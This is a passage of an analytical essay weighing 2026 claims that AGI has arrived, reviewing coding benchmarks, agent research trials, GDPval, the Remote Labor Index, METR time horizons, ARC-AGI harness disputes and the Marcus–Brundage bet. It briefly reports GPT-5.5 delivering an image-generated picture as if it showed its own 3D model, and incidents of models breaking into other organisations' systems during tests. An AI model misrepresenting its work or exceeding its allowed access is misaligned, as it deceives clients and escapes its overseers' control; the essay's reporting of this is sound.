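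Meanwhile, the best models' score on those 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% is about 587 tasks. If the engineers were right that only 482 tasks were sound, at least 105 of those passes were on broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that they accept an incomplete fix, a flaw the engineers found in 9.4% of the benchmark. On others, the model presumably guessed or remembered a requirement that the description left out.

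METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, instead paid four active maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI-written changes. The maintainers reviewed each change as they would any contribution and were not told who or what had written it. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore used 68% as the standard, so a model with 34% of its changes approved would score 50%.

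Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models' scores fell by 24 percentage points on average. Some of the rejected changes broke other code or didn't fix the problem, while others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The later Claude models in the study improved largely because their mistakes became less serious. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, for example, the share of approved changes stayed nearly the same, but many changes that would once have failed the tests were now rejected only for code quality.

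METR does not claim that agents are incapable of passing review. The agents had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually get comments and revise. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. The study also covers older models and small tasks. Its newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the human fixes averaged only about 17 lines.

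The Bun port, which had tests and a supervising engineer, is better evidence for late 2026. It's fair to say that agents now do expert software work when tests or people can return faulty code for correction. Sequoia Capital's declaration requires only a little more than this, but the agent must also be able to cope without that correction.

### Figuring things out

The essay illustrates the ability with a story about recruiting. A founder tells an agent to find someone to run developer relations who will have the respect of senior engineers and who enjoys Twitter. The agent starts with job titles on LinkedIn, finds them uninformative, and looks for good conference talks on YouTube instead. It then checks which speakers have an engaged following, and which of them have posted less lately, in case they are tired of their jobs. This leaves three candidates. One has just started a new job and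 another runs a company that has just raised money, so the agent drafts an email to the third, 31 minutes after it began.

The story ends with the draft, so readers don't learn whether the woman replied or would have been good at the job. A coding agent can find out whether its program works by running tests, often within seconds, but the founder would have to hire her and wait months to learn whether she was good at the job. "Figuring things out" therefore covers both persisting until a check succeeds and deciding what is worth trying when there is no check. Human programmers need both abilities, but an agent with good tests can accomplish a lot through persistence alone, so its success at software is weaker evidence of judgment than the same success would be in a person.

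Ignoring this difference is an old mistake. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a pioneer of machine translation, complained that people who got a computer to do something for the first time, however badly, assumed they only had to improve it. Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, and his brother Stuart compared it to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

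The comparison assumes a method that everyone knows will fail, since trees don't lead to the moon. Nobody knows this in advance about AI, and Bar-Hillel's own record shows how hard it is to judge. In 1960 he argued that no program could correctly translate "The box was in the pen" in a story about a child's toys, because a translator has to know that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen. He thought it absurd to expect a machine to have such knowledge. Today's language models handle the sentence easily. An early success doesn't prove whether progress will continue, so somebody has to keep testing the systems as they advance.

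In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent in a field close to software. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public, so the agent could not look up or remember the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models take on and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles the data it was built for. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and time on graphics processors. The human authors then graded its paper as they would a conference submission.

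The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. Kirgis and colleagues had asked collaborators beforehand to predict whether the agents would get trapped in errors they couldn't resolve. Nine of the eleven who answered expected this to happen, but the only technical obstacle that a person had to remove was a bug in the harness.

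The papers received 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with ideas much like the human authors' own, but abandoned them after experiments too small to settle anything. On the personas question, the agent planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours, but it tried one, saw some basic positive results, and stopped exploring after five hours. On the other question, the agent tested a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the human authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

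Each agent could send drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the paper, and in about fifteen rounds this reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections the human experts later made. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, much as Fable answered each criticism of its 182-page paper with another analysis. A failed software test usually points to one specific fault, but the reviews listed fatal problems beside trivial ones, and the agents gave them similar weight.

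This result warrants caution. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, so they may have been hard on a different approach. The sample was only two papers. Nobody gave a human researcher the same six days, although the original authors had taken months, and many people would also have produced a paper that deserved rejection in that time. Kirgis and colleagues also found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make their papers more exciting, and one agent produced a minor finding that interested the experts.

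GPT-5.6 Sol, run on one of the questions in OpenAI's own harness, failed in nearly all the same ways, so the failures don't seem specific to one model. The same agents that were excellent at the engineering were poor at deciding which experiments were worth running. For the systems of summer 2026, this is fairly direct evidence against the second step of Sequoia Capital's argument, though stronger models have appeared since and may do better.

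### Carrying over to other work

Sequoia Capital's evidence that the ability carries over to other professions is a list of products. The firm says that one company's agents function as a specialist doctor, another's as a junior lawyer, and others as recruiters, salespeople and chip designers, but it gives no results for any of them. Sequoia has invested in some of the companies, including the legal start-up Harvey. The ability could still carry over well even if each profession needs its own product, because a clever graduate also needs training and tools before becoming a lawyer.

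A better argument is that code can be used for almost any task on a computer. An agent that can write code can analyse a spreadsheet, edit a sound file or construct a 3D model without a special feature for each. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July 2026 by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, supports this. The centre tested models on freelance jobs in architecture, animation and music, and ran them in Claude Code and Codex, which developers use to write software. It added a way to see the screen and click, along with more than 30 professional programs. The results were far from perfect, but agents made for programmers could at least attempt work such as drawing a floor plan.

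Recent models have also improved in several fields at once. OpenAI claims that Astra leads in computer use and professional work as well as software, and that it scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. These results may not show that skill carried over from programming, because a developer can train a model separately on mathematics, software and computer use and see all three improve in the same release. Gains made that way would support the essay's prediction that more kinds of agent are on the way, but not the claim that a coding agent is already generally competent.

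The same difficulty affects the statistical evidence. Psychologists have known for over a century that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and they call the common element general intelligence. In a 2024 study of 591 language models and 12 tests, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found the same pattern in the models, and a single general factor accounted for much of it. They left open whether the factor reflects intelligence or only accumulated knowledge. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, later found a similar general factor in the scores of leading models. It also found a smaller factor that it jokingly called "Claudiness", because Claude models tended to be good at acting as agents and weaker at vision and mathematics.

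A high score in programming helps to predict a high score elsewhere, but this may be because a large company with a lot of computing power can make a model better at everything. Similarly, phones with better cameras tend to have better screens because expensive phones have both, not because improving the camera improves the screen. The correlation is useful to someone choosing between two models, but it is weak evidence about whether a model that is good at software will also do well in a field that its developers neglected.

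To find out whether skill at software extends to another field, one has to test that field, and the test has to measure what it claims to. Researchers call this construct validity. "AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark," a 2021 paper by Deborah Raji and colleagues, argues that a benchmark of "general" ability is a collection of particular tasks that somebody chose, much as the children's-book museum behind the paper's title is a collection of rooms with particular things in them. A system can master those tasks without being general. Marcus and his co-authors add that developers increasingly train models on the benchmarks themselves or on close imitations, so scores can rise without much improvement elsewhere.

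Two recent benchmarks largely meet these objections because their tasks come from paid work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs, such as preparing a price quotation for medical equipment. Another professional in the same field then compares a person's work with a model's, without labels, and says which is better. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. The model's score is usually the share of comparisons that it wins or ties.

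In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) used real jobs instead. They bought 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, along with the client's instructions and the files the freelancer had worked from. An AI gets the same instructions and files. Human evaluators then decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the projects private, so developers can't easily train on them.

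| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score at launch, autumn 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | 74% | 4% |
| March 2026 | 83% | |
| July 2026 | | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | | 41.3% |

OpenAI reported the March score for GPT-5.4 at the model's launch, and the 82% that Mollick cited was for GPT-5.4 Pro. The February scores come from *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), an assessment for Epoch AI. They appeared within weeks of the Sequoia Capital essay announcing that AGI was here. At that time, the best AI could match professionals on most of the office tasks in one benchmark but on almost none of the freelance projects in the other. An AI with a general ability to figure things out should not have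 had such a large gap between its scores.

In the earliest tests on the Remote Labor Index, coding agents had only an hour for each project and little of the relevant software, which may have lowered their scores. The organisers later gave them better tools and much more time, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4% after an early round of improvements. By July, models had up to 24 hours and a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would. Some of the rise to 15.8% therefore came from the extra time and tooling, although nobody has reported how much.

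*Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?*, a Dutch news report from Welingelichte Kringen, gives the ranking of 10 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of the projects, up from 17.9% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. Astra completed 20.8%. Within thirteen months, the original 2.5% was badly out of date as evidence that AI was nowhere near doing real work. Mazeika and colleagues had called the agents of 2025 "far from capable" of autonomous remote work. That was true at the time, but it was a poor guide to how later agents would perform.

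These results support a weaker version of the claim that skill at software carries over to other work. It carried over poorly when Sequoia Capital wrote. Agents can now do a large minority of very varied projects, either because the skill has carried over or because developers have trained them for such work. The Center for AI Safety reports that the score doubles about every three months, but a score of 41.3% can't double twice without exceeding 100%. The remaining projects may also be harder. According to Welingelichte Kringen, the agents do best at sound, images, reports and collecting data, and struggle when many files have to fit together, as in a 3D model of a house that must look right from every side.

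Agents often fail at programming too, despite their work on compilers and operating systems. The Remote Labor Index leaves out back-end development, the part of a web service that users don't see, because evaluators can't easily inspect it in a browser. The remaining software includes games and web apps, which clients judge partly by how they look and feel. An agent's skill at passing tests may not carry over completely even to other software.

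Another example shows why people still have to judge the work. One job was to draw a floor plan and produce realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a crude, misshapen 3D model and an attractive picture that was supposed to show that model but had been made with an image generator. The Center for AI Safety had built an AI judge that was meant to open the files and catch problems like this. It put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, while human evaluators put it at 6.25%. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could be useful for comparing them, but a client who relied on it would accept a lot of bad work.

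A high score on either benchmark would not show that an AI could hold down a job. GDPval's instructions are unusually complete, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse with less context. GDPval also excludes tasks that depend on talking to other people or on unwritten knowledge. Mazeika and colleagues likewise removed projects that required contact with the client. Brand and Burnham conclude that an AI with near-perfect scores would make professionals' work more like programmers' work today, with less time spent doing tasks and more spent delegating and checking them. Even an AI that never learned its firm's rules, like the insurer's forgetful claims handler, could bring about this huge change.

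### From half an hour to a century

Sequoia Capital's essay also says that agents can probably work reliably for about 30 minutes, and cites METR's finding that the length of task they can complete doubles about every seven months. The essay forecasts that if this continues, agents will reliably do a day's work by 2028, a year's work by 2034 and a century's work by 2037.

METR calls this length the time horizon. It gives a model a set of tasks, mostly in software, and uses the time that each takes a skilled person. A model nearly always succeeds at tasks that take people a minute and fails at most of those that take days. METR fits a curve through the results, which can be written as

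p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

A model with a 50% time horizon of five hours is expected to fail half the tasks of that length, so the figure doesn't show that it can work reliably for five hours. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, were 4 hours 49 minutes for a 50% success rate and 27 minutes for 80%. With those figures b is about 0.58, and the same curve gives a 90% success rate only for tasks of about seven minutes. Sequoia Capital's half an hour is close to the 80% figure, so by "reliably" it seems to mean four times out of five. The rates are also averages over different tasks, so a model might complete one five-hour task every time and another never.

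The essay's arithmetic is roughly right. A century of work is about 200,000 hours, or 400,000 times half an hour, so the time horizon would have to double between 18 and 19 times to grow that much. At seven months per doubling, this takes nearly 11 years from the start of 2026. But the date depends greatly on the doubling time. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% time horizon, which would move the date to 2032. METR's own January estimate for the 50% horizon since 2024 was 89 days, which would move it to 2030.

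The trend has also continued for longer than cautious forecasters expected. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% success rate on tasks that take people about 12 hours, which is longer than a working day. That doesn't fulfil the essay's forecast for 2028, which requires AI to do such work reliably.

In May, METR warned that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, having just reported a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview. Sequoia Capital's century is 12,500 times as long as that limit. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that are too hard for the model, and its suite contains few that take a person several days. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, the 50% point lies near or beyond the end of the data, and a handful of tasks can move the estimate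 a long way.

Time horizons also vary between fields. In 2025 METR found that models' horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were roughly 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and mathematics, although they were growing at a similar rate. Astra and its rivals have presumably narrowed that gap. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety couldn't calculate a meaningful time horizon because success rates didn't fall on tasks that take people longer, so the length of a task didn't indicate whether an agent could do it. The models couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which can be quick for a skilled person, but they produced some digital art in minutes that takes a person hours.

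The essay's examples of a century of work don't clearly require a longer time horizon either. One example, cross-referencing 200,000 clinical trials, would take a century at an hour per trial, but 200,000 agents could each do an hour of it at the same time. Another example, refactoring the entire US tax code, is a much better test, because a change to one section can affect hundreds of others and somebody has to decide what the tax code is for.

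## When a declaration is premature

People who call a declaration of AGI premature may mean that the claim was false, that the evidence available at the time didn't support it, or that it was too vague to be true or false. A newspaper can make the same three mistakes on election night. It can announce that Smith has won when Jones has. It can announce Smith's victory when officials have counted only a twentieth of the votes, which is a mistake even if Smith goes on to win. Or it can announce that a new mood has taken hold of the country, which no count could confirm or refute.

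Critics of the September claims about Astra objected that they were unproven, false or undefined. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which leaves open the possibility that Astra is AGI. The economist Basil Halperin thinks the claim was false. He told Roytburg that by the standard of a well-educated adult "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". His own trial, however, tested Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6, which needed three hours of "babysitting" to move his iTunes playlists to Spotify. Marcus complained that Huang gave "no evidence and no definitions". Other people could provide more evidence by testing Astra, but Huang would have to explain what he meant himself.

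### True by one definition, heard under another

Huang's declaration in March used a modest definition of AGI, an agent that could briefly build a billion-dollar business, though people seem to have heard it as a stricter claim. Nobody has shown that even his own standard was met. Gil Luria, who heads technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg in September that Astra could theoretically build such a company, but that "it's a hypothetical" until one person with an AI model does it or an agent does it alone.

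Agüera y Arcas told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language". By "general" he means able to do an open-ended range of things that nobody directly trained the system to do. He calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it lets a system develop a much broader range of abilities. Musser points out that people with brain damage can lose their language and still do mathematics or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning are not so cleanly separated in language models.

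By this definition, his 2023 claim was true, and he published his reasons with it. He also says that many people now use "AGI" to mean superintelligence, or to ask whether a machine is conscious. It would be odd to call his claim premature, but those people would have misunderstood him badly, and a headline can use the term without giving his definition.

### One test in three versions

The researcher François Chollet published the first ARC test in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024.

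OpenAI's o3 broke this pattern in December 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the model scored 75.7% on 100 private puzzles with six samples per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024. ARC Prize later estimated that the two runs cost $2,680 and $456,000, so the extra samples cost nearly $40,000 for each additional puzzle solved. A person would solve one for about $5. OpenAI had also trained o3 on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles.

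Chollet wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered, "arguably approaching human-level performance in the ARC-AGI domain". In the same post he warned that o3 might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, a second version of the test then in preparation, where a smart person would score over 95%. The two versions have the same format, so if "the ARC-AGI domain" covers both, his forecast undermined his claim about human-level performance.

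The forecast proved right in May 2025, when ARC Prize reported that o3 had scored 3.0% on the second version of the test. OpenAI had confirmed that this o3, released in April, differed from the model ARC Prize tested the previous December. The released model also did worse on the original puzzles, scoring about 53% on its medium setting. Still, its drop from 53% to 3% on puzzles in the same format showed that the first score had established little.

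By September 2026, scores on ARC-AGI-2 had reached 95%, about the score Chollet had given for a smart person. The December 2024 claim about o3 was now true of other systems. The claim was literally premature, and the later scores don't strengthen the evidence available when it was made. But it was qualified with "arguably", and if it referred only to the first set of puzzles, o3's score of 87.5% supported it well enough.

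ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the first two versions as measures of passive reasoning, unlike the interactive third. Leading models scored about 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at first. Then ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses and at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model works through a problem before acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results:

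| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. Astra did far better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort, so the gap between the two headline scores comes mostly from memory. The results also explain why some journalists reported 98.6% and others 99.9%. Both figures are genuine, but OpenAI advertised the score from the best of six settings.

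ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which also gives every company's model the same conditions. But the people who played the games could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so the adapter is arguably closer to the human test. OpenAI had made a similar complaint in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), five weeks before Astra's launch, so the complaint wasn't an excuse invented for Astra. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the standard harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning.

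Either harness is defensible, but both scores in a comparison should come from the same one. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a roughly eightfold improvement.

ARC Prize was surprised by how few actions Astra needed. About 500 members of the public had played the games, and ARC Prize took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that people would still finish the games in fewer actions even after AI learned to finish them, and it now acknowledges that this was wrong.

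It nevertheless wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Astra has shown this ability in small puzzle games that people learn in one sitting, but nobody has shown it for a skill that takes people months to learn, such as the insurer's way of handling claims.

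### Moving the goalposts

A defender of the Astra claim might feel cheated. For years sceptics pointed to ARC as something AI couldn't do, and now that AI can do it, the test apparently doesn't prove much. The complaint that sceptics have moved the goalposts runs roughly as follows:

1. Sceptics said that a machine that passed a certain test would be intelligent.
2. A machine passed it.
3. The sceptics then demanded a harder test.
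4. They did so only because a machine had passed the old one.
5. So everyone should ignore the new demand and accept that the machine is intelligent.

Many people accused of changing their criteria for AGI never treated a single achievement as decisive. Someone can think that AGI must be able to solve children's puzzles without thinking that solving them is enough. Chollet wrote in 2024 that passing ARC-AGI "does not equate to achieving AGI", and added that ARC Prize had repeated this dozens of times that year. Others did once treat a single achievement as decisive. Musser writes that after each advance, such as programs winning at chess and Go, the field redrew the boundary to keep people and machines apart.

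Critics can also dispute whether a machine has passed, as the argument over harnesses shows. But the accusation depends mainly on the claim about motive, and people can propose a test in good faith that later proves inadequate. Chess looked like a good test of intelligence because people who play it well can usually do many other things. It took a chess program to show that a machine could play superbly and do nothing else, and anyone who learned this from the program had a good reason to change their mind.

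ARC Prize had good reasons, unrelated to o3, to replace its first test. Chollet reported that brute-force search had been able to solve up to half of the puzzles years earlier, and that a large number of low-compute competition entries combined could now score 81%. Nobody thought those programs were AGI. ARC Prize had also been working on the second version since 2022, before o3 existed.

A sceptic who raises the standard for intelligence out of stubbornness may still be right that the earlier test was a bad one and that the machine isn't intelligent. But the sceptic can't consistently count failures as evidence against generality and ignore successes, because the probabilities after a pass and after a failure, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must average to the probability before the test. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a system is general, and expects a general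 system to pass a test 95% of the time and any other system 40% of the time. A failure lowers the probability that the system is general to 2%, and a pass raises it to 37%.

*On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a forum post, cites AI's poor performance on ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2 as its first piece of evidence. It describes these benchmarks as a deliberately low bar, on which the weaknesses of leading models are "starkly revealed". AI has since cleared both. Clearing a low bar may be weak evidence of generality, and the forecast could still come true, but its author should now be less confident in it.

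ARC Prize could yet deserve the accusation of moving the goalposts. In 2024 Chollet wrote that people would know AGI had arrived when nobody could create tasks "easy for regular humans but hard for AI". By this standard AGI had not arrived in March 2026, when ARC Prize released games that people could solve and leading models couldn't. After Astra's success, ARC Prize is considering how to test recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation. Few regular humans would find it easy to design a better AI system, so an AI could fail such a test and still meet Chollet's standard. ARC Prize would be moving the goalposts if it cited that failure as proof that AGI hadn't arrived.

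### Failed predictions on both sides

Doubters have a poor recent record on the speed of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and practised forecasters, concluded in 2026 from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Most of these experts aren't professional sceptics, and benchmark scores can rise quickly without AGI being close. But the finding weakens the argument that a declaration is premature because most experts expect AGI much later.

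Enthusiasts have also made wrong predictions. *2025 in AI predictions*, which scores old forecasts, rates as "mostly false" Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, though it notes that AI's uneven abilities make this hard to judge. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous mathematics problems with a million-dollar reward, during 2025, but none did. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, by an unreleased model. If independent reviewers confirm the proof, McLau will have been wrong about the date by less than a year.

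The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his own company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that "codes like Taelin", meaning that it could prove theorems in a proof assistant (software that checks each step of a proof) as well as he could. This definition was very narrow, and he was wrong, but people could find that out because he gave a test and a deadline. A list of failed predictions is therefore a little unfair to people like Taelin, because it leaves out anyone who says only that an era has begun.

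### Astra against criteria stated in advance

Brockman and Huang gave no criterion at the launch, so the fairest check uses criteria that existed before Astra. AGI Society compared Astra with decades of proposed tests and found many gaps. For Turing's conversation test, it relies on evidence from earlier GPT models. Other tests require a body, such as the Coffee Test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar house. AGI Society also warns against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. The unreleased model produced the proposed Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra was used to put it into a form that a computer can check. This comparison leaves the claim about Astra unsupported, but missing results don't show that it is false.

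The standard in OpenAI's Charter, "most economically valuable work", is a natural one for the company's president to use, and GDPval is OpenAI's closest test of it. Tech Trenches, a newsletter by a working programmer, points out that OpenAI left GDPval out of both the launch announcement and the accompanying safety document. At the end of October, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reported that OpenAI had still not released a GDPval result for Astra. As Tech Trenches acknowledges, the omission doesn't disprove anything.

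Outsiders have partly filled the gap. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, runs its own version of GDPval. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra ranked significantly lower on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW puts the drop at roughly 80 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. On the usual version of that scale, an 80-point gap means judges would prefer the older model's work about 61% of the time. Astra gained about as much on another of the firm's tests, which covers longer projects, so it may have improved at some kinds of office work and got worse at others.

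A good GDPval score probably would not have justified Brockman's declaration, because GDPval tests well-described tasks, while the Charter requires "highly autonomous" systems. GPT-5.4 had already matched or beaten professionals in 83% of GDPval comparisons in March, so if such a score were enough, AGI would have arrived six months before Brockman welcomed it. On the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index, which are closer to whole jobs, Astra succeeded 20.8% of the time. That is far short of the "most" in the Charter, although the index covers only a small part of the economy.

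Forrester is the only organisation that checked Astra against criteria it had published itself and announced that Astra had passed. It found that Astra builds its own tools, learns within a single session, and collaborates with people, though unreliably. However, a system could reach the first of Forrester's four stages without meeting its definition of AGI, because the definition requires software to act autonomously "across domains" and the first stage requires only effective work "within a specific domain under close supervision". Forrester also writes that this stage arrived a year earlier than anybody had thought remotely possible, although its own forecast was for some time between 2026 and 2030.

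### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

The most detailed standard comes from the bet that Marcus and Brundage signed on 30 December 2024, ten days after o3's result on ARC. They agreed that an AI able to do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 would be strong evidence of generality.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; understand a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
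| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check |

A panel of judges will decide who wins the bet, and it can allow about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work for each task. The AI can be adapted somewhat to each task, but ten entirely separate systems would not qualify. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus picks, and if Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to one that Brundage picks. At those odds, Brundage would need about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average.

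An AI that could do everything on this list that an ordinary adult or an expert can do would score only six. To pass, it would need at least two more from the hardest group, so passing requires more than the abilities of a well-educated adult. Roytburg's article presents the list as a way to make the well-educated-adult definition concrete, but the list is harder and older. Marcus co-signed the scorecard with that definition in October 2025, ten months after the bet. Forrester's complaint that Marcus shifted from the definition to the list therefore needs qualifying, because Marcus had already endorsed both standards and chose the harder one. Nobody seems to have published Astra's score on the easier standard.

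The programming task is especially relevant to declarations that follow software demonstrations, but none of the well-documented demonstrations would clearly pass it. Carlini's agents wrote ten times as many lines as the task requires, but their compiler had many bugs. Cursor's browser relied on existing components, and the bet excludes programs that merely join existing libraries together. Sumner's agents were given half a million lines of Zig to translate rather than a plain-language description. The operating system started from an engineer's request, but outsiders haven't tested how many bugs it has. These shortcomings are only limited evidence against a declaration, since very few human experts reliably write 10,000 lines without a bug either.

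Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence for the video game task, although commercial games are much longer and more varied than ARC Prize's puzzles. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster gives an 80% chance that by the end of the year an AI would play Pokémon or a similarly difficult game at least as well as a typical ten-year-old, which is an easier task. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the last task, but the bet requires 20 successes on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

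Marcus had predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, and after Astra's launch he put the total at one or two. His count doesn't settle the bet, because he is a party to it, and Brundage can still win with a later system. In *AI #197*, thezvi already calls GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model but complains that it is less useful in many ways.

### Should people stop looking for a threshold?

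Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would regard most of this checking as irrelevant. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, written after OpenAI released o3 in 2025, they compare AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a real milestone because a nuclear explosion was unmistakable and its effects were immediate. They argue that AGI's effects will be neither obvious nor immediate, since new technologies take decades to spread through an economy. A company's announcement that it has built AGI would therefore give businesses and governments no reason to change their plans.

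Some critics divide definitions of AGI into three kinds and object to each. Whether a system meets a definition based on economic impact, like the one in OpenAI's Charter, depends on society as much as on the system. However capable an AI is, it can't outperform medical researchers if society rightly refuses to let it experiment on people. A definition based on human-like understanding is hard to test because researchers can't easily observe what happens inside the system. A definition based on benchmark scores encourages developers to raise the scores without making anything useful.

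They still thought it "isn't crazy" to call o3 AGI. They imagine a more reliable version that finds any information online and runs any program it needs. If asked to play chess, it would download a chess engine and win. Such a system would meet several definitions of AGI, but they expect it would still fail badly at many real jobs. This argument, published more than a year before the disagreement over Astra, describes that disagreement well.

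Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about danger is less convincing. They distinguish an AI's capability (the tasks it can solve) from its power (what people allow it to affect), and argue that people can keep its power limited however capable it becomes. But Live Science describes incidents in 2026 in which AI models broke into other organisations' computer systems during what should have been routine tests, although nobody had decided to give them that power. These incidents don't show that AGI is a useful threshold, because they happened without anyone first establishing that the models were AGI. A warning about the specific ability to break into computers would have been more useful, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want early warning of AI that can improve itself.

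*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) objects to AGI as a goal for researchers and describes six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. One is an illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word and assume they want the same thing. Another is presenting exploratory work, where researchers try things to see what happens, as if it had confirmed a prediction. A software demonstration is exploratory in this sense, and anyone who later calls it proof of AGI is treating it as a test, although nobody defined one beforehand.

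They are also wary of ARC, because a famous benchmark attracts publicity and encourages companies to chase the top score. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all published ARC results for their models in 2025. But a benchmark can still do some good when companies use it for advertising. The ARC series exposed weaknesses that higher scores elsewhere had hidden (o3, for example, scored 3.0%), and its organisers replaced each version as AI caught up.

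Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers set more specific and more varied goals, and that more communities and academic fields help choose them. They accept that Morris and colleagues avoid some of the traps, but they reject keeping AGI as a goal under a better definition. This is mainly because people want AGI as a single unifying vision, which conflicts with variety, and because the word attracts hype however carefully anyone defines it. For researchers who must have one overall goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". That is a better aim than AGI, but it is even vaguer, so it falls short of their own call for specific goals.

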